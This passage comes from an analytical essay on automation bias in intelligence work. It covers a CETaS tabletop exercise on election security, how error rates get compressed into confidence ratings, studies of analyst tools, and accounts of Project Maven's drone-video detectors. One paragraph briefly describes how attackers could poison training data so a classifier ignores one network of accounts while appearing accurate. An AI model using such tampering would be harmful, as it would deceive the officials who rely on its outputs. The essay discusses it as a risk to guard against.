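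Both sponsors had reasons to want wider use of AI. In a foreword, the director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee warned of "drowning in data" without it. The UK Government announced the report in *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, which also presented AI as a valuable tool for senior decision-makers. Hughes and colleagues agreed about the benefits, and one interviewee feared an "intelligence failure" if analysts could not use AI to get through the growing volume of data. These participants worried about under-reliance at least as much as over-reliance.

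British analysts have professional standards relevant to both problems. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Lord Butler's review found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government then created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose Common Analytical Standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

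AI brings some of these standards into conflict. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI can demonstrably provide insights that other methods cannot, refusing to use it would breach the requirement to be comprehensive. But independence requires analysts to challenge the output, and they might not if they thought the system infallible. Checking each output by hand could also cancel the gain in timeliness. A unit that measures comprehensiveness by the number of documents its software has processed could meet that standard while its analysts had less and less time to check anything.

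One interviewee suggested that analysts might pay less attention to alternative sources because an AI tool could return the expected answer much faster. This is the closest the interviews come to automation bias. Hughes and colleagues include the remark in a table showing how AI could worsen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, but the table has no row for automation bias. The behaviour resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contradicting evidence. It might be especially hard to notice, because the analyst, the software and the earlier assessments would all support the same conclusion. However, the remark is a prediction, and the table's examples are hypothetical, such as a system that repeats old estimates of a military threat because it was trained on old assessments.

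One interviewee wanted to put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question machine outputs. Another introduced the term "context assurance" for weighing the risks of using AI on a given problem, such as opacity, against benefits such as speed. Both ideas are sensible, but Skitka's student crews made no fewer errors when researchers reminded them to verify, so an on-screen reminder is probably not enough. Requiring analysts to record their own view before the software shows its answer might work better. It would also create a record of unaided judgement, which intelligence units usually lack.

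### The election-security exercise

In January 2024, CETaS ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants work through an imaginary crisis as if it were real. The 16 participants were senior officials from several government departments and agencies, and the scenario concerned election security. The officials received intelligence assessments that drew on results from a machine-learning classifier, software that sorts items into categories. The researchers had invented the classifier and its results but designed the system to be technically plausible. They wanted to know how much technical detail officials would need before they trusted such intelligence enough to make a high-stakes decision.

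The officials scrutinised the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than is usual for other sources. A minority asked for more technical detail, such as how the researchers had trained and evaluated the models and how the system had performed in the past. All the officials were uncomfortable with models they could not interpret, and they asked for corroborating evidence that they could interpret. They also wanted more context from open and secret sources.

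The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. For example, a classifier might detect that thousands of accounts had begun posting the same false claim about polling stations, but it takes a different kind of judgement to decide whether a foreign government was behind them or a domestic group whose followers copied each other. The officials thought AI-enriched intelligence could justify starting an investigation or directing the collection of more information, but was not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

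Officials who knew more about AI led the discussion, and the others could not join in parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Participants considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room.

This evidence gives some reason to doubt that senior officials will accept whatever an AI system produces. The caution is a little more credible because it went against the sponsors' hopes for the technology. But the evidence does not show that analysts avoid automation bias.

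Most experiments on automation bias study the person who uses the aid, but the officials read a finished assessment. Skitka's students could look at gauges that contradicted the aid. The officials could ask for more information, but they had much less opportunity to verify the output or to neglect to do so.

The exercise also could not show whether the officials' caution was appropriate, because the classifier was fictitious and had no true error rate to compare with their trust. Refusing to act until analysts had found a second source would be sensible if a real classifier were right six times in ten. With one that was right 99 times in 100, the same refusal might be under-reliance and lose valuable days before an election.

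The comparison with other sources is informal too. The researchers compared the officials' behaviour with what is typical, but intelligence does not usually come from an unfamiliar system with a technical expert on hand to discuss it. Horowitz and Kahn's survey allowed a firmer comparison because it included both AI and human advisers. The exercise could have used two rooms, with identical assessments attributed to a classifier in one and to an established human source in the other. Sixteen people would still be enough to detect only a large difference, especially if each room discussed the case together.

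Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them. Officials also have good reason to ask searching questions about AI in front of colleagues from other departments, since few people lose standing by being careful. Because the officials discussed their views with each other, the 16 views were not independent. If the two most technically confident people began by criticising the model, the rest may have followed them. On an ordinary working day, the same officials might read the assessment alone between meetings and ask nothing.

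### From error rates to one confidence rating

The officials asked for more detail, but Hughes and colleagues propose removing most of it before it reaches them. They call this four-step process "dimensionality reduction", a term borrowed from statistics.

1. The analyst obtains several measures of how well the model performs, along with information about where the model and its training data came from.
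2. The analyst simplifies these into two, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines the two into one rating of "statistical confidence".
4. The rating helps the analyst to choose words from the Probability Yardstick, a standard scale of phrases for how likely something is, and to write the Analytical Confidence Rating, a statement of how much confidence the analysts have in the judgement.

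The official sees only the result of the fourth step, and there are good arguments for this. Ministers have little time, and they already receive other intelligence this way, without reading an informant's file. The analyst is also better placed to interpret error rates. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill to interpret. Hughes and colleagues point out that even established statistics can confuse leaders. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled to understand key statistics during the pandemic.

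The cost is that different kinds of error become one. The measures in the first step include precision and recall:

precision = hostile accounts flagged / all accounts flagged

recall = hostile accounts flagged / all hostile accounts

Low precision invites commission errors and low recall invites omission errors. Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a hostile campaign. The unit can set a high or a low confidence threshold:

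| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Hostile accounts flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Hostile accounts missed | 55 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 45% | 90% |
| Share of all accounts sorted correctly | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The bottom row shows almost the same accuracy for both settings, and a program that flagged nothing would score 99%. Hughes and colleagues may have a more careful measure of accuracy in mind, but any single figure must give some weight to false alarms and some to misses, and the official doesn't know what weights the analyst chose. The same rating can't serve both an official who wants to expose one account as hostile and one who wants to announce that the campaign is over. The first needs to know the precision, because at the low threshold 40% of the flagged accounts are innocent, and the second needs to know the recall, because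 at the high threshold the classifier has missed more than half of the campaign.

Past performance can also mislead when conditions change. Suppose the unit keeps the low threshold during a quieter month, when only ten of the 10,000 accounts are hostile. If the classifier still catches 90% of them and wrongly flags the same share of innocent accounts, it will flag nine hostile accounts and about 60 innocent ones. Its precision falls from 60% to 13%, although the software is unchanged. Models can also deteriorate, and Hughes and colleagues cite research in which performance declined over time in 91% of cases as new data diverged from the training data.

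The software often consists of several models in sequence. For example, one might transcribe a call, a second translate the transcript and a third mark the translation as threatening. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. An analyst who receives only the last model's score could base their confidence rating on its 90%. An agency may also use AI when it collects the material, so some of the detail may already be missing when the all-source analyst sees it. Hughes and colleagues say that analysts should expect access to the measures they need, but this is a requirement for the future and doesn't show that analysts have them now.

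Lord Butler found that caveats were missing from assessments long before AI was involved, and in one case from the US interviews a rough machine estimate reached senior people as fact. To guard against this, Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain assessment for everyone, a technical annex on request, and optional expert briefings before major decisions. These measures would help officials who know what to ask, but only a minority in the exercise asked for technical detail, and the official who knew least might not realise that the wording left out a precision of 60%. It would be safer to state the one or two error figures that bear on the decision in the main text, in plain terms such as "about four in ten of these accounts are probably innocent".

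### When readers do not know that AI was involved

The officials in the exercise knew that the assessments drew on AI, but in practice readers often may not. Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts mention AI only where it matters to the judgement, because labelling every minor use would overload readers. They want formal guidance on which uses to mention. Participants generally agreed that a final report would usually need only a statement that AI had contributed.

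This limits what the exercise can predict. If officials scrutinise intelligence because of an AI label, they will not apply that scrutiny to unlabelled reports. Missing labels also make corroboration harder. Officials were more willing to trust AI when interpretable non-AI evidence supported it, but they can apply that test only if they know which evidence came from AI. Hughes and colleagues also suggest comparing the outputs of several models, which helps less if the models were trained on the same data, since they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

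One interviewee worried instead that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. In the exercise, however, officials who learned that a classifier was involved became more demanding. Both reactions are plausible, since an official who distrusts AI may see a label as a warning, while one who admires it may take a page of statistics as a sign of quality. A small trial could test this by giving officials the same report with no label, a short label or a technical annex.

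Hughes and colleagues expect officials to seek less assurance as they get used to AI, and think expert briefings may eventually become unnecessary. This prediction is worrying given the risk of automation bias. An official learns nothing about how well a classifier recognises hostile accounts by using AI to plan holidays or summarise emails. Scrutiny should fall when a particular system has a good record on comparable cases, and rise again if the system or the opponent changes.

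The recommended training could have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues want basic briefings on AI for decision-makers "to build their trust" in AI-enriched assessments, but a well-calibrated official might trust them less after such a briefing. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background in AI followed it most often, which is another reason for caution, though their survey did not test training. A briefing that showed officials several convincing outputs, some of them wrong, would at least let them practise doubting what AI produces.

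### Questions outside the exercise

Hughes and colleagues left tactical and operational decisions out of their study. The officials in the exercise could ask for an expert and wait for another source, but the officer who nearly sent an aircraft carrier's crew to battle stations had to judge the warning at once. An officer under that time pressure can do neither, so the officials' caution is a poor guide to what a watch officer would do.

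The study also excluded the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify investigations or warrant applications. This is an important gap, because officials thought such intelligence was useful for triggering investigations. People tend to ask for less proof to open an inquiry than to take military action, so a false output could more easily get through at this stage. Babuta and colleagues warn that a faulty machine analysis could lead to more mistaken intrusion into someone's private life. It could also shape the later evidence. If investigators watch a man because a classifier flagged him, they will collect more about him than about his neighbours, and some of it may look suspicious only because there is more of it.

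Hughes and colleagues did not examine hostile tampering, which would be a real possibility in an election-security crisis. Babuta and colleagues describe how attackers could corrupt training data so that a system learns to classify particular malware as harmless. The same method could teach a classifier to ignore one network of accounts. Because the classifier would perform normally on everything else, its accuracy, its historic consistency and the confidence rating that the analyst passed to the minister would all look good.

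## Studies in which analysts described their work or tried out tools

The officials in the election-security exercise could ask for more evidence, but in a working unit the analysts have to check a machine output before it goes into a report. Several groups of researchers have asked analysts how they check evidence and what they would need to check software as well. Most of these researchers wanted to design better tools, so they asked about requirements and did not count errors. The analysts usually described their work or reacted to a demonstration, and very few had the tool in front of them.

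### How analysts check one another

*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2021) reports interviews with six experienced analysts in UK defence intelligence. The researchers left out a seventh, whose role was too different. Hepenstal worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research agency. Each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes on a video call describing a memorable task from start to end. Like the critical incident technique in the US interviews, this method starts from a remembered case. One researcher grouped the statements into themes, and the analysts checked diagrams of their own accounts. The study involved no AI tool.

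The tasks followed a similar course. Something unusual or a customer's question prompted the work, and the analyst formed a first idea of what was going on, followed leads, tested the result and wrote it up. Other people did much of the testing. One analyst described assigning a colleague to play devil's advocate, and thought that an author who could not justify a statement to that person probably needed to review it. The analysts also kept an audit trail back to the source reports, so that they could answer if someone asked three years later, "why did you say that?"

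These habits should help against commission errors, as long as the audit trail includes what the software showed at the time. If the unit has replaced the system three years later, "the system flagged it" will be a poor explanation. They help less against omission errors. One analyst compared the job to that of a family doctor, who finds nothing wrong in most cases and investigates the few that seem different. An audit trail begins with a claim in a finished report, so whatever the analyst or the software set aside may leave no trace.

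In an earlier draft of the paper, Hepenstal and colleagues describe how automation could make this worse. Software might pull names and relationships out of incoming reports and put them in a database, so that analysts no longer had to read the reports. This would save time, but analysts learn what is normal by reading hundreds of reports in which nothing much happens. One analyst had picked out two significant items from a pile of reports because they were a new capability or activity in a new area, which only someone who knows what is normal can see. Less reading would explain the fading skills that some US participants saw in their colleagues. The effect of automation is still a prediction, since nobody compared analysts who read the reports with analysts who used only the database. The published paper suggests showing analysts what is typical next to each alert as a partial remedy.

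### Sources that analysts can trace

Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) developed CISpaces, a prototype that helps analysts build and compare explanations of an event, and describe it in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research.

An analyst drags reports into a workspace and draws links to show which claims support or contradict each other. The software then works out which combinations of claims are compatible and presents them as competing hypotheses. It also stores each item's provenance (who produced it, from what and when). In the developers' example, people fall ill in a fictional city after an explosion at a pumping station. One explanation depends on the claim that emergency crews used local water. The provenance record traces this claim to a year-old crisis report, so the claim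 and the explanation both fail. An accuracy score for the software would not have revealed that the report was out of date.

Before building the tool, the developers held a three-hour focus group with five experienced analysts from an international agency. The analysts valued access to primary sources but said they often had to rely on second-hand information. They mainly wanted any new tool to save time.

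Six other analysts, from the UK and the US, then evaluated CISpaces without using it. They watched a ten-minute video demonstration and answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. For most questions about the tool's value, the median answer was above neutral, but with six people that can happen even if only three agree with the statement. Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the answers and found that greater ease of use was associated with lower usefulness. This contradicts the usual results with such questionnaires, and they attribute it to the small sample.

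The open answers are more useful. All six analysts thought it very important to track provenance. One explained that different reports of a single piece of information can look like several pieces, as when one software output lies behind both an intercept and a video. But the analysts wanted the provenance record to stay out of the way until someone asked for it. That is understandable on a crowded screen, though it makes weak automation bias more likely. In the developers' example, the analyst would see the date of the water claim only if they were suspicious enough to look it up.

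The analysts also disagreed about what makes an analysis robust. One wanted an audit trail for the conclusion, and another wanted assurance that the analysis had survived critical review. Two others mentioned the amount of data behind the analysis. Judged by the amount of data, a program that has processed a million messages will look robust even if it processed them incorrectly.

Some analysts doubted they would have time for the tool. One expected drawing the diagrams to take ten times as long, and said "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". The paper's abstract claims that the methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis", but the evaluation measured only opinions. The study could have tested performance by giving the analysts the old crisis report and counting how many noticed the date.

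### Reasons that analysts can defend

Analysts who can trace a claim to its source must still persuade a superior that it matters. Chris Baber, Emily McCormick and Ian Apperly studied this problem for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, in a project that CREST dates to 2019–2020. They reviewed the literature on explanation and held workshops at the National Cyber Security Centre (the CREST report calls it the National *Computer* Security Centre). Their main result was a theoretical framework for explanation, informed by discussions with practitioners. It does not measure how practitioners respond to machine outputs.

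In the framework, one person has explained something to another when they agree on which features of a situation to attend to and why those features are relevant. CREST distinguishes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a set of features that typically occur together, a belief gives a reason why they do, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to action. Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, give an example from a training exercise in which suspects move boxes by yacht and van. Some documents list the contents as machine parts or electrical goods, while another item mentions white powder. Software might group the shipments into a cluster because they share features. The analyst believes the labels are false, and the resulting policy might be to order forensic reports on the boxes already recovered.

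A superior will probably question the belief. What if the boxes really did contain machine parts? To answer with the software's help, the analyst must be able to change a feature and see whether the software still makes the link. Baber and colleagues argue that few AI systems supported this, and that most presented their features and left the user to work out why they mattered. They also warn that users may mistake a correlation in the software for a cause. Chatbots, which came into wide use later, will readily answer a what-if question, but the answer may not reflect how the system reached its result.

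Baber, in *Why Are You Telling Me That?*, adds that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as how the algorithm works. This is close to what the British analysts wanted from their audit trails, since managers who ask why an analyst named a particular ship seldom want details of the model's training data.

Responsibility for a wrong output also extends beyond the analyst. *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) discusses accountability alongside collaboration, algorithmic transparency and management. Managers decide how many minutes an analyst may spend on a check, and recording good reasons is of little use if nobody has time to read them.

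People may miss a computer's errors even when they compare its answers with their own. Baber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants managed congestion at motorway ramps. Participants entered an action, a reason for it and their reading of a graph, then compared their answers with a computer's, which were sometimes wrong. They often didn't notice when the computer had identified a different ramp or misread the graph. Baber and colleagues think the problem is worst when a computer is right more than about 80% of the time but not always, because users then have to check it more closely than a poor or perfect one.

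The participants were not intelligence analysts, and the paper gives no error rates. Still, the result suggests a limit to having analysts record their own view first, because they must then compare the two answers line by line, including tedious details such as a ramp number.

### How a finding reaches other analysts

After an analyst accepts a machine output, other people may act on it, and they hear about it through both official and unofficial routes. For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (2023), Block, Bookner and colleagues interviewed US analysts during an eight-week summer conference at North Carolina State University in 2022. The conference aimed to design software that would write each analyst a tailored daily report. The participants had six months to 26 years of experience in fields such as signals, language and satellite or map-based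 intelligence. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers used a notetaker instead of recordings and had planned only eight to ten interviews.

Participants said that many reports "die" once they are in a database, because interested people get no notification or miss it. Information then travels through professional networks, as analysts phone colleagues, talk over the cubicle wall and sometimes walk each other through a finished report. Block and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They had completed only a first round of coding and included points raised in as few as one interview.

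These studies did not examine how machine outputs spread, but the findings suggest some possibilities. A phone call can carry caveats that a one-line report leaves out, such as that a label came from a detector and looked doubtful, but the caller can also omit them. Suppose that software labels a crane truck as a missile transporter, and an analyst mentions it by phone to three colleagues. A week later the analyst rejects the label and corrects the database. The colleagues may not see the correction, because they never needed the database entry. If two of them mention the transporter to a fourth person, it will sound like two reports. CISpaces could not expose the duplication, because its provenance records cover only what someone has put into the system.

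Personal networks may also affect which outputs analysts use. If analysts hear about relevant reports from people who know their interests, there may be no one to vouch for an alert from an unfamiliar system. Analysts could then overlook a correct output because no colleague told them about it, just as a colleague's call can spread a wrong one.

### Stated needs and observed use

Analysts in these studies asked for sources they could trace and a record of the reasoning that they could defend later. The interviews by Hughes and colleagues also recorded what people said they needed. Designing tools around such requests is reasonable, because nobody can check a source that the software hides, but the requests are weak evidence of what analysts would do with the tool on a busy day.

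One reason is that the requests conflict. The focus group wanted provenance but, above all, wanted to save time. An analyst can ask for both in an interview but has to choose between them at the end of a shift. Incentives may favour speed, since Block and colleagues heard that the number of reports analysts issue affects their promotion. Analysts also know what a good answer sounds like. Their training teaches scepticism, and the focus group described a sceptical profession. *A Sea Change for Intelligence Analysis?*, a CREST guide introducing another analysis tool, warns that professionals such as intelligence analysts often depart significantly from the rules they say they follow.

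The CISpaces questionnaire shows some sign of the same gap. The analysts had generally used argument-mapping software before, but used it much less in their current jobs. They still tended to agree that they would adopt a new tool built around argument maps. Toniolo and colleagues assume that intention leads to use, as researchers who use this type of questionnaire usually do. Perhaps the analysts would have used CISpaces because it does more than the older tools, but their work histories are a reason to doubt it.

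Fewer studies observe analysts at work. In *Role of Automated Open Source Systems in the Intelligence Analysis*, Thomas, Damera and Haselkorn asked one expert in political analysis to assess the political stability of the uranium-mining region of northern Niger. He thought aloud while working with the output of a commercial system that processes open sources. Thinking aloud shows which items a person turns to and which they pass over, before they know how things turned out. It may also make them more careful than usual. One expert cannot show what is typical, and a researcher cannot immediately check an assessment of political stability against a known answer.

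| Study | Participants | What they did | System involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepenstal and colleagues | 6 UK defence analysts | Recounted a past task | None |
| Toniolo and colleagues, focus group | 5 analysts from an international agency | Discussed their work | None |
| Toniolo and colleagues, evaluation | 6 UK and US analysts | Watched a video and answered questions | Prototype |
| Block and colleagues | US analysts (8 to 10 planned) | Described how information reaches them | None; the daily-report tool was an idea |
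| Thomas and colleagues | 1 political expert | Thought aloud during an analysis | Output of a commercial product |

None of these studies followed a tool through months of routine use in an agency, perhaps partly because managers were slow to allow the newest tools. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, describes managers who had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Both organisations want faster adoption and consider these restrictions too cautious. Summarising is risky too, because an analyst who reads only the summary cannot notice what it omits, and a unit that treats summarising as the safe option might not check for omissions at all.

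Ellison's *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) is a conceptual and technical primer for all-source analysts who already receive such outputs. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and it aims to teach analysts rather than study them. To test whether reading it changes their behaviour, a trial could give analysts summaries with a few planted omissions before and after they read it, and log how often they open the original documents.

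## Accounts from users of Project Maven

Project Maven is the US military's best-known attempt to have software find things in drone video. The Pentagon started it in 2017, and US forces have since used its software in Somalia, Afghanistan and Iran, and to help Ukraine. Most analysts in the design studies recalled past tasks or watched a demonstration, but Maven's users worked with the tool during operations. Public evidence of how they treated its outputs comes from officials' speeches, company claims, think-tank papers and interviews by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 history *Project Maven*. In these accounts, some analysts switched the software off, and an artillery targeter approved its suggestions one after another.

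### From boxes on drone video to a targeting platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017, and Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel, ran it day to day. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start on a narrow problem with plenty of data, where failures would not kill anyone. Drone video seemed to fit, because a team of analysts working around the clock could make use of only a fraction of what one drone recorded. People labelled more than 150,000 images to train the first detectors, which reached analysts in early December 2017.

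The detectors identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a reconnaissance drone. According to Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team also linked them to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculated an object's coordinates and showed the object on a map. Such coordinates can also be used to aim a weapon. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an extract from her book, Manson writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to help target people and objects, although the project's stated aim was to sort through footage.

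The best-known product today is Maven Smart System, a map-based platform built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and uses more now. The sources include drone video, satellite pictures and signals intelligence. When a detector finds a possible target, a yellow box appears on the user's screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects the target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The software can recommend and rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform.

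Palantir has also added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson explains that these models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the targets. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Such a pattern is harder to check than a single detection, which an analyst can check by looking at the image. To check the pattern, someone would have to go back through the thousands of detections, and few people would have time for that during an operation.

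### Retraining in the field

A week after combat trials began, the first algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited by Trajectory. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after users in Somalia had begun to find it helpful.

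These figures may describe different places and versions, but both could also be true of one detector. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and the detector marks 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around trees and rocks. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its 180 boxes are wrong. An official could correctly report the first figure while an analyst correctly complained about the second.

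Local scenery caused many of the errors. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, told a conference in May 2018 that staff in Africa Command, where the project deployed its first algorithm, had retrained it six times in five days. The defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the team had put a "train AI" button on the analysts' screens. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, the analyst could press the button to save the frames before and after that moment. The project's staff relabelled the frames, the developer retrained the algorithm, and the new version went back to the field, sometimes in less than a day.

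The button lets analysts correct outputs they doubt, and a log of its use would be a useful record of rejected outputs. But it collects only the errors that somebody notices. If an analyst accepts a false detection, or if the analyst and the software both miss a truck, nobody presses the button and the next version is no better at that task. Frequent updates also make it harder for users to learn what the software is good at. An analyst might learn to distrust it near palm trees a few days before an update fixes that problem.

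A detector can also score better because it has fewer categories to distinguish. Manson, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), recalls that in one early case Microsoft found subclasses of object too hard to identify and cut its algorithm's categories to people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithm could not. Analysts still had to make that judgement, which mattered most for a strike, and an accuracy figure for the two categories would not show how well they made it.

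### The confidence threshold

Floyd also described a "slide rule" that let operators set how confident the algorithm had to be before it showed them a detection. He said some might want only detections it was at least 80% sure of, while others might go down to 20% to see things a person would not normally notice. He added that "a couple of times" in the field the algorithm had already picked up things the human eye had missed.

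The minimum score an operator sets for displaying detections affects how much checking they have to do. If the scores were accurate probabilities, four out of five boxes scored at 20% would be wrong. An operator who set the minimum there would expect to reject most of the weakest detections, much as the signals collector in the US interviews used a system to find signals but ignored its identifications. At 80%, the operator would see fewer boxes, most of them correct, and would have less reason to keep checking, which is when Baber and colleagues expected errors to be hardest to catch. The operator would also get no box for a real vehicle that scored 79%.

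The confidence scores are probably least reliable when a detector is first used in a new place. An algorithm trained without images of palm trees may label one as a person and give that label a high score, so a high threshold would not remove the error. Until someone has compared the scores with what was there, the operator can't know whether eight in ten of the boxes scored at 80% are correct or only three.

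Letting each operator choose the confidence threshold also complicates later inquiries. If the day shift sets it at 20% and the night shift at 80%, activity in a village may seem to stop after dark because the software showed the night shift fewer detections. An investigator who has the video and the report but not the settings could mistake the night shift's omissions for carelessness.

### Analysts who switched it off

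In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson describes what happened when the first algorithms reached Baledogle, a base in Somalia. They assessed each frame of video separately, so they could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, which made its marker flicker on and off. They also picked up everything. The analysts found this distracting and very quickly stopped using the software. According to Kraus, Manson's book describes special operators who found it useless and disconnected it.

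This may have been good judgement, even though it looks like under-reliance. A flickering display that was mostly wrong could easily have made the analysts worse at watching the video. To find out, the project would have needed to compare how many people and vehicles the analysts found with the software on and off. Neither Hendrix's interview nor Kraus's review mentions such a comparison.

The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and who worked among them, in effect as free labour, and encouraged them to try the algorithms again. They also adjusted the display, because a solid blob over a person could hide a weapon on their shoulder that a box left visible. Then, during a live US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Even a person whose job was to promote Maven had thought it would never work, and Manson says this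 detection began to change the minds of its sceptical supporters.

The display changes were a sound reason to go back to the software, since they removed a real obstacle. The detection of the person in the bushes was a weaker reason. It showed that the algorithm could sometimes detect what people missed, but one success is little evidence that a detector is reliable when more than half its boxes are wrong. People are also more likely to retell a success like this than a routine false detection. Manson says the software stayed "extremely shonky" for years.

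Cukor argued that the only way to improve AI and develop users' trust and know-how was to put it on the battlefield before it was reliable. He was probably right that developers learn faster from real users. But a programme that aims to build trust can easily count analysts' return to the software as a success, whether or not they are right to rely on it.

### People and software compared

The Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better than people. Manson told The Wire China that one reason was the lack of a baseline for human performance. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software could search areas far too large for people to cover, and people could then verify what it found.

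The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed Maven Smart System in its exercises, compared its soldiers with the software at identifying tanks. According to Bloomberg's 2024 feature on Maven, the soldiers were correct 84% of the time and the software about 60%, or less than 30% in snow. Developers have since retrained the algorithms, so these figures are out of date, but they are still useful because they cover both human and machine accuracy.

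How much a unit should rely on the software depends on whether a person would otherwise have examined the picture. If a soldier with an 84% success rate examined 100 pictures of tanks and always accepted the software's answer, the number of correct identifications would fall from 84 to 60. But if there were 1,000 such pictures and soldiers had time for only 200, they would identify 168 tanks and the software would identify 600. (This leaves out false alarms, which would take up some of the soldiers' time.) The software could therefore be less accurate than a soldier on every picture and still help the unit, provided that someone checked its detections and nobody assumed that the 480 tanks it found in the other 800 pictures were the only ones there.

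Most of the figures Manson has published since then concern the machine alone. She told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military took algorithms that worked in the desert to the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects differed. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell which tanks had lost their turrets, so they couldn't judge whether a strike had succeeded. US forces collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms, in some cases overnight. Scores began to recover, but she gives no final figure.

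By 2025 a Maven algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but on a drone boat with one camera, a drop of spray could interrupt its tracking. An operator who has learned to rely on a detector over a desert could easily trust it too much in the first snowstorm, and the interface might look the same.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

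The clearest account of possible over-reliance concerns an Army artillery targeter, who found targets for guns and rockets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises Manson's account of him. He was sceptical at first but changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes an officer in the book, probably the same man, using these words to describe agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

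This is unusually good evidence of reliance because it describes what he did, not how he felt about the software. But it doesn't show whether he was wrong. Neither GZERO Media nor Kraus reports how many of the suggestions were false, how often he rejected one or how long he looked at each picture. If the software had marked 20 tanks in a column on an open road, a quick click for each would be reasonable. It would be automation bias if some of the boxes were false and a second look, or another data feed on the same screen, would have shown him the mistake.

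The users in the Somalia account and the targeter were different people who did different jobs with different versions of the software, so the two cases don't show that Maven's users went from relying on it too little to relying on it too much. The accounts suggest several things that changed between them, but not how much each mattered.

The software improved, at least where developers had retrained it on local images, which justified more reliance on it. The number of targets also grew. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a digest of the Bloomberg feature, describes soldiers at a North Carolina base in 2020 studying satellite images while an AI program scanned the same images. The program prompted them to confirm one target, a decommissioned tank, before it sent a message to a rocket launcher. Two years later, Kraus recounts, the corps was passing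 the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest.

Each decision also came to involve less manual work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that targeting used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. This was tedious, but it may have given several people a reason to look at a detection again. With everything on one platform, people recheck a detection only if they decide to.

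Cukor has argued that platforms like Maven give analysts more time to think. Before such platforms, he said, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS similarly concludes that Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. That could happen if commanders let their staff spend the time saved on checking. If commanders ask for more targets instead, each target may get no more thought than before, or less.

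Some imagery analysts still appear to rely very little on the software. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who was the NGA's director for analysis, writes that analysts in US intelligence organisations still scan images by hand and treat automation as advisory, even when models outperform people working alone. Her information runs to January 2026. She says this is because analysts are personally responsible for their judgements and have little official guidance on how to handle confidence scores, and because some worry about what their expertise will be worth if machines see things first.

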